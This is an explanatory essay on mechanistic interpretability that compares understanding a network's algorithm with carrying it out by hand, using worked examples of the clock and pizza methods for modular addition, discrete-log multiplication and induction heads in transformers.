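# Understanding a neural network's algorithm versus carrying it out in one's head

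## What is the difference between understanding an algorithm and carrying it out?

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for computing something, such as the quotient of two numbers or the alphabetical order of a list. Understanding an algorithm means, roughly, knowing what its steps are and why they lead to the right result. Carrying it out means taking those steps on a particular input. People can often do one without the other. This difference matters in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal steps that produce it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers adjusted during training rather than on rules written by a programmer. Researchers have worked out the procedures that some small networks use, but a reader can understand every line of the explanation and still be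 unable to run the procedure mentally.

In school arithmetic, by contrast, pupils can often carry out an algorithm they don't understand. A pupil who learned long division by rote can divide 7,406 by 23 on paper. She finds that 23 goes into 74 three times with 5 left over, brings down the 0, divides 23 into 50, and carries on until she has 322. But she may not be able to explain why she brings down the 0. The 5 left over stands for 5 hundreds, which make 50 tens, and the 0 adds no further tens. Skemp (1976), writing for mathematics teachers, called this "rules without reasons" and contrasted it with knowing both what to do and why. He admitted that until recently he would not have counted rules without reasons as understanding.

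A programmer can understand insertion sort, a simple way of putting a list in order, even though she could not sort 500 names with it in her head. The method takes the names one at a time and moves each back past the names already in order until it reaches one that belongs before it. She can explain that this always works because the names already placed are in order at every stage, and each step adds one more.

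### Four abilities

The two cases differ in more than one respect, so we distinguish four abilities. Describing a procedure means stating its steps. Predicting it means saying how it will behave on some input without running it. Tracing it on paper means running it by hand and writing down the intermediate results. Executing it in the head means running it step by step on a concrete input, with no paper or device.

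The programmer can describe insertion sort and predict much of its behavior without sorting anything. If the 500 names arrive in alphabetical order, each name after the first needs one comparison, for a total of 499. If they arrive in reverse order, the second name needs one comparison, the third needs two, and so on up to 499, for a total of 124,750. She could also carry out the method with index cards, but a well-shuffled list needs about 62,000 comparisons, which would take about fifty hours at three seconds each. To do it in her head, she would have to remember the order of up to 499 names while finding a place for the next one.

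A clerk who has filed letters this way for years can run the procedure well but may never have put it into words. The rote pupil can recite and trace the steps of long division, but she cannot say what would go wrong if she left one out. Describing a procedure evidently comes in degrees, from reciting to explaining, and philosophers disagree about how much of it understanding requires.

A person can predict an algorithm's output without understanding the algorithm. For example, anyone who knows the alphabet can predict the final output of any correct program for sorting names, without knowing how it works. Predicting the number of comparisons is a better test, because that number depends on the method. A person can also get the right answer in their head without carrying out the algorithm. Most people can put four names in order mentally, but they probably just see which comes first instead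 of running insertion sort.

### Function, algorithm and implementation

The usual vocabulary for this distinction comes from *Vision* (1982) by the vision scientist David Marr. He argued that one has to understand any information-processing device at three levels, and he explained them using a supermarket cash register.

The top level, which he called computational theory, covers what the device computes and why. The register computes addition, the function that maps each pair of numbers to their sum. It adds rather than multiplies because shoppers expect a bill to follow rules that together define addition: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price.

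The second level is how the computation is done, which includes a way of representing the numbers and an algorithm that works on that representation. The two depend on each other. For example, adding is easy with Arabic or binary numerals, but multiplying is hard with Roman ones. A single representation usually still allows several algorithms for the same function. The third level is the physical implementation. A child who adds two numbers from right to left, carrying when necessary, may be using the same algorithm as the register, though one runs on a brain and the other on wires and transistors. Marr's other example was a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, that played tic-tac-toe using a standard unbeatable algorithm.

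So reaching the same answer doesn't prove that the same algorithm was used. For example, insertion sort and selection sort produce the same final list. Selection sort searches the whole list for the alphabetically first name, puts it at the front, and repeats the search on the rest. If both are stopped halfway, after 250 names, insertion sort has put the first half of the original list in order and left the rest untouched, while selection sort has already put the first half of the final list in place. Marr relied on such differences. He noted that different algorithms fail in different ways when pushed to their limits, and he and Tomaso Poggio used evidence from human perception to reject their own first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes, without changing their theory of what the visual system was computing.

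Some small networks trained on addition work by rotating points around circles. A person who adds the same numbers by carrying digits will always get the same answers as such a network without executing its algorithm. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) urge interpretability researchers to state which of Marr's levels a claim belongs to. Saying that a language model completes sentences grammatically is a claim about its function. Saying that it first finds the subject, then works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and then picks the matching verb is a claim about its algorithm. Saying that a particular set of neurons encodes the subject's number is a claim about its implementation. They think much of the existing research has concentrated on implementation.

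### Anyone could run a network, in principle

In 1936, when the mathematician Alan Turing analysed what it means to compute something, a computer was a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) records that many thousands of people in business, government and research did calculations by rote. Turing asked what such a person can do in a single step. In the passages reprinted in Epstein and Carnielli's *Turing and Post on Computability* (1989), Turing's human computer works on paper divided into squares, sees only a limited number of symbols at once, and changes at most one at a time. His next step depends only on the symbols in view and his "state of mind". The limit on what he can see is realistic, since nobody can tell at a glance whether a row of nines has fifteen digits or sixteen.

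Turing then replaced the human computer's state of mind with a written note. The computer can stop and forget all about the work, as long as he leaves a note explaining how to continue. Turing imagined a worker who does one step at a sitting and then writes the next note. This worker needs almost no memory, because everything is on the paper, and he doesn't need to know what the calculation is for. The *Stanford Encyclopedia*'s definition of an effective method likewise requires a finite list of exact instructions that a human being could follow with paper and pencil, without insight or ingenuity.

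A trained network's calculation satisfies that definition. It consists of multiplications, additions and a few standard functions, applied to values with a limited number of digits. Computers perform many of these operations at once. A person cannot, but could in principle do them one at a time, since, as Marr observed, any parallel program can be rewritten as a series of single steps. Robin Gandy, Turing's doctoral student, later proved a result of this kind for a broad class of parallel machines. So anyone who can do arithmetic could run any network, given enough time and paper.

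The words "in principle" matter in that sentence because a method can have too many steps for a person to carry out in practice. The *Stanford Encyclopedia*'s own example of such a method is the truth-table test in logic, which checks a formula under every combination of true and false. A person can in principle apply it to any formula, but a formula with 20 variables needs 1,048,576 rows. The interesting practical question about networks is therefore how many steps there are and how much a person must keep in mind along the way, which depends on what the network computes.

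### What a transformer computes

Interpretability researchers mostly study transformers, the type of neural network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then revises these vectors in a series of layers, multiplying them by numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one input to the next.

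Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe each layer as two additions to a running vector at every text position. Leaving out a rescaling step, a layer does this:

- vector after attention = old vector + output of the attention heads
- new vector = vector after attention + output of the MLP

An attention head moves information between positions. From each position's vector it computes three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the query at one position by the key at another, number by number, and adds up the products to get a matching score. If the query is (2, 1) and two earlier positions have the keys (3, 0) and (0, 1), the scores are 6 and 1. The head divides each score by the square root of the number of entries in the query (here 2), applies an exponential function, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The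 first position gets a share of about 97% and the second about 3%. The head mixes the two positions' values in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by a table of weights, and adds the result to the vector at the query's position. It does this for all positions at once, which human attention cannot do.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) processes each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by a table of weights to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple function to each number (in the original design, replacing negative numbers with zero), and multiplies the result by a second table to return to the original length. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into logits, one score for each possible next token. The token with the highest logit is the network's top prediction.

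Each of these operations requires only school arithmetic and a calculator's exponential key, but there are too many for a person to carry out. A standard transformer does roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so a network with a billion weights does about a billion multiplications per token. At ten seconds per multiplication, with no breaks, a person would need more than three hundred years to process one token.

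### Why a full list of weights explains little

If someone did carry out the network's computation, they would have its answer and three centuries of intermediate results. Like the pupil who learned by rote, they would probably have correct working but no idea why it gave the right answer.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that a researcher can write the code that defines and trains an image-recognition network in under 100 lines. After training, the researcher also has every weight and every elementary operation, which is in one sense a complete description of the network. Yet Lillicrap and Kording know of nobody who feels that they grasp how it tells a cat from a dog. In terms of the four abilities, the weights are enough for tracing, but they don't provide a description that a person could use or a way to predict an output without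 doing the whole calculation.

Reverse-engineering a network means trying to recover its algorithm from its weights. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares this to working backwards from a compiled program, when only the machine instructions remain and the readable code is gone. In this analogy, the weights are the instructions and the vectors the network computes are the contents of memory. A line such as y = x + 5 means nothing until one knows what x and y stand for, so most of the work is splitting those vectors into parts that each have their own meaning. Barez and colleagues call the usual result a circuit, a subset of the network's components and the connections between them that together produce some behaviour. They also warn that a circuit that passes its tests may be only one of several mechanisms at work. An explanation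 is faithful if it matches the steps the network actually takes, and matching the network's outputs does not establish that.

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this kind of understanding can go far, because they hold that it requires a compact description, which some tasks do not allow. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found comparable rules for Go, despite a long tradition of instruction books. Lillicrap and Kording expect networks that recognise images or use language to be more like Go, because such networks encode a great many particular facts about a complicated world. They suggest studying how networks learn instead. Olah is more hopeful. He points out that compiled operating systems are also enormous, and that engineers often come to understand them eventually. But he expects explaining a network to take at least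 as much work as explaining a large program.

The disagreement is about whether an account must be compact to count as understanding. If Olah is right that it need not be, people could understand a network piece by piece even though nobody could hold the whole procedure in mind, let alone carry it out mentally. The two positions hardly conflict on simple tasks. Lillicrap and Kording allow that good models are possible where the world is simple, and adding two numbers is one of the simplest tasks a network can perform.

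## How does a small network add numbers by rotation, and could a person do the same?

Modular addition works like counting hours on a clock. Seven hours after 9 o'clock it is 4 o'clock, because the count starts again at 12. To add two numbers modulo 12, one adds them as usual and subtracts 12 if the total is 12 or more. Any other whole number can replace 12. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 50 + 90 comes to 140 − 113 = 27.

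Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a single-layer transformer on this task. The input is three tokens (the two numbers and an equals sign), and the network outputs a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. Each number is an arbitrary symbol to the network, with nothing to indicate that 50 comes after 49. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking. A memorised list of answers would not help with unseen pairs, so the network must have learned some method, which Nanda and colleagues set out to recover from the weights.

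### Adding by turning

If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, 50 lies 50/113 of a turn from 0 and 90 lies 90/113. Turning by both amounts makes 140/113 of a turn, which ends in the same place as 27/113 of a turn.

The network does something similar on several circles at once, and each circle spaces the numbers differently. On a circle with frequency k, consecutive numbers are k/113 of a turn apart, so the number x lies at kx/113 of a turn, ignoring whole turns. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which they call its key frequencies.

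The network represents each point by its coordinates, not by a fraction of a turn. On a circle of radius 1, the coordinates are the cosine and sine of the point's angle. If w is the angle between consecutive numbers (2πk/113 in radians), the algorithm adds a and b as follows.

1. For each key frequency, look up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Find the coordinates of the sum with the angle-addition identities:
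   - cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   - sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. For every candidate answer c from 0 to 112, compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).
4. Add up each candidate's results over the five frequencies and choose the candidate with the highest total.

This works because a cosine is 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and less than 1 otherwise. For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every circle contributes 1 and the total is 5. Since 113 is prime, a wrong candidate's angle is not a whole number of turns on any circle, so it scores less than 5.

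The table of input vectors carries out step 1, the attention heads and the MLP carry out step 2, and the last tables of weights carry out steps 3 and 4. Anyone who remembers some trigonometry can now describe the procedure and explain why it works, which nobody could do from the weights alone.

### 50 + 90 on five circles

At frequency 14, the number 50 lies at 14 × 50 = 700 steps, where each step is 1/113 of a turn. Subtracting six whole turns (678 steps) leaves 22/113 of a turn. In the same way, 90 lies at 17/113. The two turns add up to 39/113, which is where 27 lies, because 14 × 27 = 378 steps, or 39 more than three whole turns.

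The network has to reach this result using coordinates. The point for 50 is (0.341, 0.940) and the point for 90 is (0.586, 0.811). The first identity gives 0.341 × 0.586 − 0.940 × 0.811 = −0.563, and the second gives 0.827, which are the coordinates of the point at 39/113 of a turn.

The table repeats this for all five frequencies. Positions are in 113ths of a turn, and the last three columns give the scores of three wrong answers. The right answer, 27, scores 1 in every row. For simplicity, the table weights all the frequencies equally, whereas Nanda and colleagues fitted a separate weight to each.

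| Frequency | 50 | 90 | Their sum, and 27 | Score of 26 | Score of 35 | Score of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 22 | 17 | 39 | 0.712 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 55 | 99 | 41 | −0.367 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 16 | 74 | 90 | −0.651 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 66 | 51 | 4 | −0.692 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | 47 | 48 | −0.969 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | | | | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

With frequency 14 alone, the number 35 would score 0.998 against 1 for the right answer, a tie when rounded to two decimal places. The two numbers differ by 8, and 8 × 14 = 112, so they are almost neighbours on that circle. At frequency 35 they are almost opposite each other, which cancels nearly all of the number 35's earlier score. The number 43 scores well at both frequencies but badly at frequency 52. It ties with 11 for the highest total score of any wrong answer, 2.59, so the right answer wins by a wide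 margin. Nanda and colleagues give this margin as the reason the network uses several frequencies.

The margin also helps a person working on paper. With five circles, she could round every sine and cosine to one decimal place before scoring the candidates and still be certain of choosing 27.

### How much work is it?

Nanda and colleagues did not count the steps a person would take, so the counts here are our own and apply to the idealised four-step version.

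Step 2 produces 10 intermediate values, two for each frequency, using 20 multiplications and 10 additions or subtractions. Scoring one candidate then takes 10 multiplications and 9 additions, so 113 candidates take 1,130 multiplications and 1,017 additions. Finding the highest total takes 112 comparisons. The person also needs a table of 1,130 sines and cosines. At ten seconds per operation, one sum would take about six hours.

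Understanding the algorithm makes it possible to trace it on paper in a day. Working from the weights would take a person about 26 days, because the network's dimensions imply roughly 226,000 of them, each requiring one multiplication at ten seconds apiece. A person still couldn't carry out the algorithm mentally, because they would have to keep the ten intermediate values and the best score so far in mind through more than a thousand multiplications, which is well beyond the capacity of working memory.

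The school method, 50 + 90 − 113, takes one addition, one comparison and one subtraction. The rotation method takes more steps, and the difference grows with the modulus. With a modulus of about a million, the school method involves a few more digits, but the rotation method has to score about a million candidates.

Someone who understands the rotation method can find shortcuts. For example, no candidate's total can exceed 5, so she can stop as soon as one reaches 5. Counting up from 0, she would stop at the 28th candidate and save about three quarters of the scoring. Even this shortcut changes the algorithm slightly, since the network scores all the candidates at once.

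She can also skip the scoring if she uses exact fractions, because one circle is then enough. At frequency 14 the answer lies at 39/113, so she needs the c for which 14c leaves a remainder of 39 when divided by 113 (14c ≡ 39 mod 113). Multiplying both sides by 8 turns 14c into 112c, which is equivalent to −c, and 39 into 312, which is equivalent to 86. So c is equivalent to −86, or 27. Many people could do this calculation in their heads.

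But it's a different algorithm for the same function. It has no list of candidates and no scores, and it uses one circle instead of five. It also begins by adding 22 and 17, which is a modular addition. On a circle with frequency 1, the person would add 50/113 and 90/113 and subtract a whole turn, which is the school method with every number divided by 113.

A person who adds angles as numbers is adding in the ordinary way, whereas the network has to combine coordinates and then compare the result with each possible answer. This difference is easy to miss because picturing the network's method as adding angles is what makes it understandable.

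### Does the network really do this?

Nanda and colleagues tested in several ways whether the four steps are a faithful account of the network.

The researchers first looked for waves in the weights. A Fourier transform splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies, and an arbitrary list would normally contain some of each. The network's table of input vectors contained only six frequencies in significant amounts, and the later parts of the network used five of them. The weights leading from the MLP to the logits also consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at those five frequencies, with an error below 0.55%. Of the MLP's 512 neurons, 433 responded mainly to a single frequency.

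Next they compared the formula with the network's outputs, about 1.44 million logits covering every pair of inputs and every candidate. With five adjustable weights, one for each frequency, the formula explained 95% of the variance among them. They then replaced the network's logits with the formula's and measured the test loss, a penalty that grows as the right answers on unseen pairs get less probability. It fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The loss should have risen if the missing 5% had been an important part of the method, so much of that 5% seems to be interference that worsens the network's predictions.

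Removing any one of the five key frequencies significantly increased the loss, and removing all five reduced performance to chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved performance. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, gave similar results with three or four key frequencies each; one used 2, 9, 19 and 31. The general method recurred, but a person who had learned one network's frequencies could not reuse them for the next.

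Although none of them could have run the algorithm mentally, Nanda and colleagues also used their description of it to help explain the training. They tested how well earlier versions of the network did using only the five frequencies. This measure began to improve before accuracy on unseen pairs did. They concluded that the network had built the rotation method gradually, and that the sudden jump in accuracy came later, while training was removing what remained of the memorised answers.

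### Clocks and pizzas

The evidence is strongest for the beginning and end of the algorithm. How the network gets from two points to their sum is more complicated. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four attention heads each roughly multiply sines and cosines at one frequency, while the other two mainly strengthen the input signals. That left much of step 2 to the MLP. They showed that the MLP's output contained the coordinates of the sum but didn't explain how the MLP computed them.

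In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with a modulus of 59 and found a second way to combine the points. They called the method of Nanda and colleagues the clock algorithm and the new one the pizza algorithm, because it uses the inside of the circle as well as the edge.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points. On a clock face, the point halfway between 9 and 7 lies in the direction of 8. Doubling 8 gives the correct sum, 16, or 4 o'clock. Averaging doesn't require multiplying the inputs together, and the network can double the angle using absolute values, which an MLP computes easily. Zhong and colleagues approximate cos 2t with |cos t| − |sin t|. Both expressions equal 1 at 0° and 0 at 45°, but the approximation is rough in between. At 30° it gives 0.37, while cos 2t is 0.50.

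The method fails when the inputs are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The centre has no direction to double. In the scores this appears as an extra factor:

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For 50 + 90 with the same five frequencies, the pizza formula gives the correct answer, 27, a total of about 2.57 instead of 5. The inputs lie almost exactly opposite each other on the circle for frequency 41, so that circle contributes only 0.04. The number 43 still scores about 2.00, so the margin between it and the correct answer is much smaller.

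Zhong and colleagues could use this formula to predict mistakes, which is a harder test than predicting right answers. They restricted a network whose attention heads always gave the two inputs equal weight to one circle. Its accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between the inputs, as the formula predicts, and it got 32.8% of sums right overall, compared with 91.4% when it had three circles. The pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variance in the single-circle outputs, while the clock formula explained about 75%. A network with ordinary attention and three circles got every sum right, and its accuracy did not depend on the distance between the inputs.

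For a person, averaging two points is simpler than multiplying their coordinates, but scoring every candidate answer would still take hours. Many of the networks used neither method. By Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, only about 34% of their successful one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did around 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. The researchers left the other methods for later study.

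### Inside the MLP

Zhong and colleagues tried every input to check that the MLP doubles the angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, objected that this explains nothing about how the MLP doubles it, since trying every input amounts to running the MLP over and over. They proposed a stricter standard, under which someone understands the MLP better if they need less computation to guarantee its behaviour on all inputs.

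They studied pizza networks with a modulus of 59 and 512 neurons. Most neurons respond to one main frequency and have their own phase, which is a shift around the circle. Each neuron takes a wave at half that frequency, replaces its negative part with zero (written as ReLU in the formula below), and adds the result to the candidates' scores in a wave whose phase is twice as large. If there were infinitely many neurons, with phases φ spread evenly around the circle, their total would be an integral with an exact value (here k stands for the angle w used above):

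∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c))

Here φ runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is the clock score, apart from the constant 2/3. The full pizza score also includes the factor for the distance between the inputs. A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it can only approximate the integral. Yip and colleagues compare each neuron to one of the rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. In the network they examined most closely, the neurons' total was within 3% to 5% of the integral.

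He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found a similar mechanism in simpler two-layer networks. The output phase is again double the input phase, and the phases are evenly spaced. They describe the result as a majority vote, in which each neuron's output is noisy but the noise cancels in the sum.

Yip and colleagues' understanding is incomplete by their own standard. They could guarantee only that the error was below a limit of 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, without running every input. They repeated parts of the analysis on 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron used the same main frequency for input and output, and in 78 of those 100, the phase doubling held closely at all the key frequencies.

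This more faithful account makes the procedure harder to carry out. A person can multiply two decimals in one step, but the network gets a similar result by adding up the outputs of many neurons. Scoring 59 candidates directly from 512 neurons takes 30,208 multiplications, whereas the idealised version with that network's four key frequencies takes 472 (again our own arithmetic).

### Are there really two algorithms?

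Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, think that Zhong and colleagues drew the wrong distinction. They looked at all the neurons for one frequency together, before the MLP sets negative values to zero. In both kinds of network, including one that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock, the values formed a filled disc, as expected from adding the two points. A clock should have produced only the disc's edge. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

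*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports evidence for the clock instead. In its networks, trained with a modulus of 31, the score of the right answer hardly depended on the distance between the inputs, which is the sign of a clock. Adding pizza terms to the clock terms barely improved the fit. The paper also shows that a good fit alone doesn't establish which algorithm a network uses, because the clock formulas explain 81% of the variance in artificial data made to follow the pizza pattern, and the pizza formulas do equally well on clock data.

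A finding by Yip and colleagues may reconcile these results. In the pizza network they examined most closely, the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the final logits, while the pizza formula explained 86%. The neurons also respond weakly to a second frequency, twice their main one, and this response contributes most where the pizza method is weakest. A network can therefore average the points partway through its computation and still produce scores that look like a clock network's. If this also happens in other networks, the 95% fit that Nanda and colleagues found is good evidence about how their network scores candidates but much weaker evidence about how it forms the sum. A person who worked through the clock version by hand would get nearly the same scores whichever method the network used, so she could not tell from them whether she had followed the network's steps.

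### A common scheme

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) look for what all these methods share. Their answer comes from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which is about recovering a number from its remainders.

Suppose the modulus is 91, which is 7 × 13. To add 50 and 90, one can work with remainders. Dividing by 7 leaves 1 and 6, which add up to 7, so the answer's remainder is 0. Dividing by 13 leaves 11 and 12, which add up to 23, so the answer's remainder is 10. The numbers below 91 that leave 10 after division by 13 are 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88, and only 49 is also divisible by 7. The answer is therefore 49, which matches 140 − 91. Each remainder gives a set of candidates, and the two sets have only one number in common.

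A prime modulus such as 113 doesn't split in this way, but the circles do something similar less sharply. At frequency 14, five candidates score above 0.99: 11, 19, 27, 35 and 43. Frequency 35 rules out 19 and 35, and frequency 52 rules out 11 and 43, which leaves 27. McCracken and colleagues call a group of near neighbours like the first five an approximate coset, and the whole scheme the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. They found that it fitted both kinds of transformer and MLP-only networks, with one to four layers. They also proved that, if neurons respond to waves as described, a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer from the rest. Their trained networks followed this pattern, except those with one hidden layer and no trainable table of input vectors, which use every available frequency. The researchers do not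 know why, or how many neurons each frequency needs.

The scheme is easier to grasp than the trigonometry, and a person can run the exact version for 91 on paper in a minute, or perhaps mentally. But the paper presents it as a template that different networks fill in differently. Doing what a network does for 113 still requires the graded scores, because no single circle gives a yes or no for each candidate.

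### Multiplication on a relabelled circle

Multiplication shows how much understanding can depend on finding the right description. Transformers also learn to multiply modulo 113, but earlier researchers who looked for key frequencies found energy spread over all frequencies. Multiplication seemed to use a different method that was harder to understand.

Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that earlier researchers had put the numbers in the wrong order. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3, if one subtracts multiples of 113 along the way. The exponent is the number's discrete logarithm. To multiply two numbers, one adds their exponents and subtracts 112 if the sum is 112 or more. For example, 50 is 3 to the power 66, and 90 is 3 to the power 97. The exponents add up to 163, and subtracting 112 leaves 51. The product is therefore 3 to the power 51, which is 93. Ordinary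 multiplication gives the same result, since 50 × 90 = 4,500, which is 93 more than 39 × 113.

So modular multiplication is modular addition with different labels. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) had already noted that the mathematics allows the same kind of waves in both cases. Nguyen looked for these waves in a trained network of the same design as the one Nanda and colleagues studied. With the numbers in their usual order, none of the 512 neurons responded mainly to one frequency. After Nguyen reordered the numbers by exponent, 496 did, and the input vectors had four key frequencies. The pattern appeared for ten primes and in about 80% of the training runs with modulus 113. Nguyen relies on these patterns and doesn't report removing frequencies to see whether the network fails, so the evidence that the network depends on those frequencies is weaker than it is for addition.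 He also doesn't claim that this is the only possible algorithm.

The relabelling left the network unchanged but let researchers recognise a method they already knew in what had looked like noise. Anyone who had followed the explanation for addition could now understand multiplication in a few minutes. Carrying out the method is as laborious as before, since the network still rotates points and scores every candidate. A person with a printed table of the 112 exponents could multiply by looking up two numbers, adding their exponents, and looking up the result, but she would add exponents such as 66 and 97 in the ordinary way, not by rotation. To do this in her head, she would first have to memorise the table, in which neighbouring numbers such as 50 and 51 have exponents as far apart as 66 and 6.

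## How does a network continue a repeated pattern, and could a person do the same?

Given the letters D R K P D, most people would guess that R comes next, because R came after D the first time. Language models learn to make the same guess by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that followed it. This rule is much simpler than the rotation method for addition, which takes over a thousand multiplications. It works for any tokens, including ones that have never appeared together before. Researchers call the rule induction, by analogy with inductive reasoning, and they call the attention head that finds and copies the R an induction head.

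### Two heads in successive layers

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out how a small transformer continues a repeated pattern. It needs two attention heads, one in each of two layers.

The head in the first layer copies information from each position to the next. At R it adds numbers that mean "preceded by D", at K it adds numbers that mean "preceded by R", and so on. It adds them to a different part of the vector from the token, so R's position still contains R.

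The induction head in the second layer compares the last D with all the notes. It makes its query (what to look for) from the current token, its keys (what to search) from the notes, and its values (what to copy) from the tokens. The query D matches the key "preceded by D", so the head copies the R from that position and raises R's logit.

The table gives an idealised version in which a match scores 5 and anything else scores 0. The exponential function turns 5 into about 148 and 0 into 1, so almost all the weight goes to R.

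| Position | Token | Note from the first layer | Score for the last D | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | none | 0 | 0.66% |
| 2 | R | preceded by D | 5 | 97.4% |
| 3 | K | preceded by R | 0 | 0.66% |
| 4 | P | preceded by K | 0 | 0.66% |
| 5 | D | preceded by P | 0 | 0.66% |

If the current token has not occurred before, a real induction head puts most of its attention weight on a special token at the start of the text and copies nothing useful.

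One layer is not enough because all the heads in a layer work at the same time, from the same vectors. Before the first layer has finished, nothing at R's position indicates that D came before it. A head in that layer could match the last D with the earlier D, but then it would copy D instead of R. An earlier layer has to move the information about D one place to the right, to R's position, before a later layer can make the comparison.

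A transformer can also do this using positions. A head in the first layer finds the earlier D and copies its position, 1, to the last D. A head in the second layer adds one and copies the token at position 2. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of this version in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Both versions predict R, so they are different algorithms for the same function. A person looking at the letters on a page probably works more like the position version, finding the earlier D and looking one place to the right without first labelling every letter with the one before it.

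### The original evidence

Elhage and colleagues studied transformers without MLPs, which are easier to analyse. They could describe what each head did in a one-layer model, but wrote that there was "far too much there for one to hold the model in their head". They compared this kind of understanding to understanding what it means to query a large database. The two-layer model was more like a computer program, because its induction heads followed a general rule.

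Researchers tested the rule by giving the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with such a sequence, yet the induction heads still attended most to the token that had followed the current one before. The researchers also examined the model's weights and found that, in every induction head, the comparison favoured identical tokens and the copying step raised the logit of the copied token.

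Olsson and colleagues extended the work to 34 transformers, the largest with about 13 billion weights. They defined induction heads by what they do on repeated random tokens, so they could look for them in models too large to reverse-engineer. They also measured in-context learning, which is how much a model's predictions improve as it gets more text, using the difference in loss between the 50th token and the 500th.

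In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly the 2.5 billionth and 5 billionth token. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads appeared in the same period. One-layer models developed no induction heads and little in-context learning.

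Induction heads and in-context learning might share a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each key combine information from its own token and the previous one, which does the first head's job without a separate layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning too, and deeper models developed it earlier. The team also removed heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times, and found that almost all the in-context learning in small models without MLPs came from induction heads.

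The rule also explains some mistakes. In the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Models became worse at predicting "Potter" there during the period when induction heads formed, because they gave "Dursley" a higher probability. Anyone who knows the rule could have predicted this error without running the model. The rotation method's errors are rarely this easy to predict, because finding the closest wrong answer takes a lot of arithmetic.

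### What later work confirmed and corrected

Later studies have kept finding induction heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured how much weight heads put on the right token in repeated random sequences. The best head in each of eight small open models scored between 0.869 and 0.978, while a random head would score about 0.011. Removing the best head damaged copying, but removing the MLP in the same layer did at least comparable damage. The two-head account therefore probably leaves out something important in ordinary models.

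The number of induction heads also varies between models. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 in ordinary models with 1.7 billion weights, tested on sequences of 128 tokens. Models with a separate component for copying had only 4 and copied better. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that in a model with 160 million weights, some heads became stronger as others weakened. If heads can compensate for one another, the effect of removing one may understate how much the network relies on induction.

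*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that large models also copy by meaning. When a model is about to repeat "windowpane", which it splits into several tokens, some heads attend to the first token and copy only that. Others attend to the end of the word, where the model tends to store the meaning of the whole word. When the researchers disabled 32 of the heads that copy single tokens in Llama 2, which has about a thousand heads in total, and asked it to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead. Disabling the heads that copy meanings impaired translation but not the copying of nonsense.

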